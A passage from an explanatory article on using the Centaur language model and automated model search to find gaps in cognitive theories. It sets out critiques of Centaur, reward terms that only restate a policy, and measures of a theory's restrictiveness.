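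They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average. Each expert's weight is σ times a reliability score plus (1 − σ) times 1, where the score halves with each step down in reliability (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125). Approval from the best expert alone is worth 1, and approval from the two weakest is worth 2 − 1.625σ. Someone with σ above 0.62 therefore follows the best expert, while someone with a lower σ follows the majority. This model's AIC was 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

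The search can run without a person. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, gave another language model the code of a simple choice model and the responses that Centaur predicted better than that model did, and asked it to rewrite the code. After five rounds, the average AIC across runs was 80.7 and the best was 71.7. The AIC penalizes fitted parameters but not the search through many candidate programs, so the best run probably looks somewhat better than it would on new people.

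### The dispute over Centaur

Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but doubt that this makes it a model of the mind. Namazova and colleagues had it play on its own, with its own choices as its history. In one task, the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through. Centaur adapted only weakly to the switch, and in some runs it kept choosing the option that had been better. A model can predict well and still fail this way. If a participant repeats the previous choice 95% of the time, a rule that predicts repetition with 95% probability has an NLL of only 0.20, but it ignores rewards when it plays on its own. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur also predicted people worse than a specialized model.

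Binz and colleagues had also simulated Centaur on a gambling task that tests how people explore. It earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. On the same task, Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's choices didn't change as people's do when more rounds remain. The two teams measured different features of the behavior, so both results may hold.

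*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* tests Centaur with some of its inputs removed, which is the test that matters most for gap analysis. Centaur outperformed cognitive models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on some tasks without the history of choices. The paper concludes that much of Centaur's advantage comes from dependencies between successive choices. Where that is true, the responses Centaur predicts better will point to repetition, and a researcher who adds reward features to explain them will be fixing the wrong part of the model. This objection applies less to the product-rating example, because the pattern concerned the ratings themselves and the researchers fitted the rival models to each participant.

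Other objections are about explanation. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, see a fundamental limitation in how Centaur understands instructions. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that it lacks basic human limits and therefore behaves implausibly under simple manipulations. O'Grady (2025) reports critics' observation that it recalls far too many digits and responds with superhuman speed. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that the comparison left out models built on established theories of the whole cognitive system, which may have been stronger rivals.

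Binz and colleagues themselves described turning Centaur into a theory as future work. A more favorable paper, *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), proposes using models like Centaur to generate artificial behavior for testing theories, provided that researchers keep checking the models against held-out human data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching behavior indicates matching mechanisms. Centaur doesn't need human mechanisms to reveal gaps in a cognitive model, but it must predict the relevant choices better than that model does, and for reasons the researcher can trace to particular inputs.

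### When the reward only restates the policy

Adding a term to the reward can never lower the best achievable likelihood on the training data, so it is always tempting to add another. If the researcher gives every exit at every junction its own bonus for each destination, the reward can equal the log-policy reward and close the gap to any direct model with the same inputs, but it has then become a list of what drivers do at each junction.

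Held-out trips expose reward terms that fit noise, but not terms that only restate the driver's policy. With enough data, those terms predict new trips on the same roads as well as the direct model does. A more general term also makes predictions about other roads, which can turn out to be wrong. Unlike separate bonuses for Mill Lane and Station Road, a bonus for familiar roads implies that a driver who has to use some third road for a month will be more likely to choose it afterwards.

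The terms added later to the moral model come closer to restating a policy. The value of a doctor applies in every dilemma that includes one, but a term for a car heading toward humans who are crossing illegally, with animals on the other side, covers only one narrow class of cases and is hard to interpret as a value.

The economics paper *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) proposes measuring this danger by reporting a theory's restrictiveness alongside its completeness. To measure restrictiveness, researchers generate artificial behavior and check how badly the theory fits it. With ten junctions, a model with a single weight on travel time can match only a few of the possible patterns of turns. A model with ten separate bonuses can match them all, so even a perfect fit to real drivers would be almost no evidence about how they behave.

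This also qualifies the 95% score for prospect theory. Fudenberg and colleagues had warned that the score might come from the theory's flexibility. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) finds that prospect theory and two rivals rule out little conceivable behavior when researchers can choose the parameters freely. When Einsiedler took parameter values from earlier studies instead of fitting them to the new data, prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness, expected utility kept 85%, and disappointment aversion kept only 3%.

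Researchers could test a route model the same way, by fitting its weights in one city and scoring it in another. Weights on travel time, turns and familiarity would still produce predictions in the second city, but bonuses for individual junctions would not.
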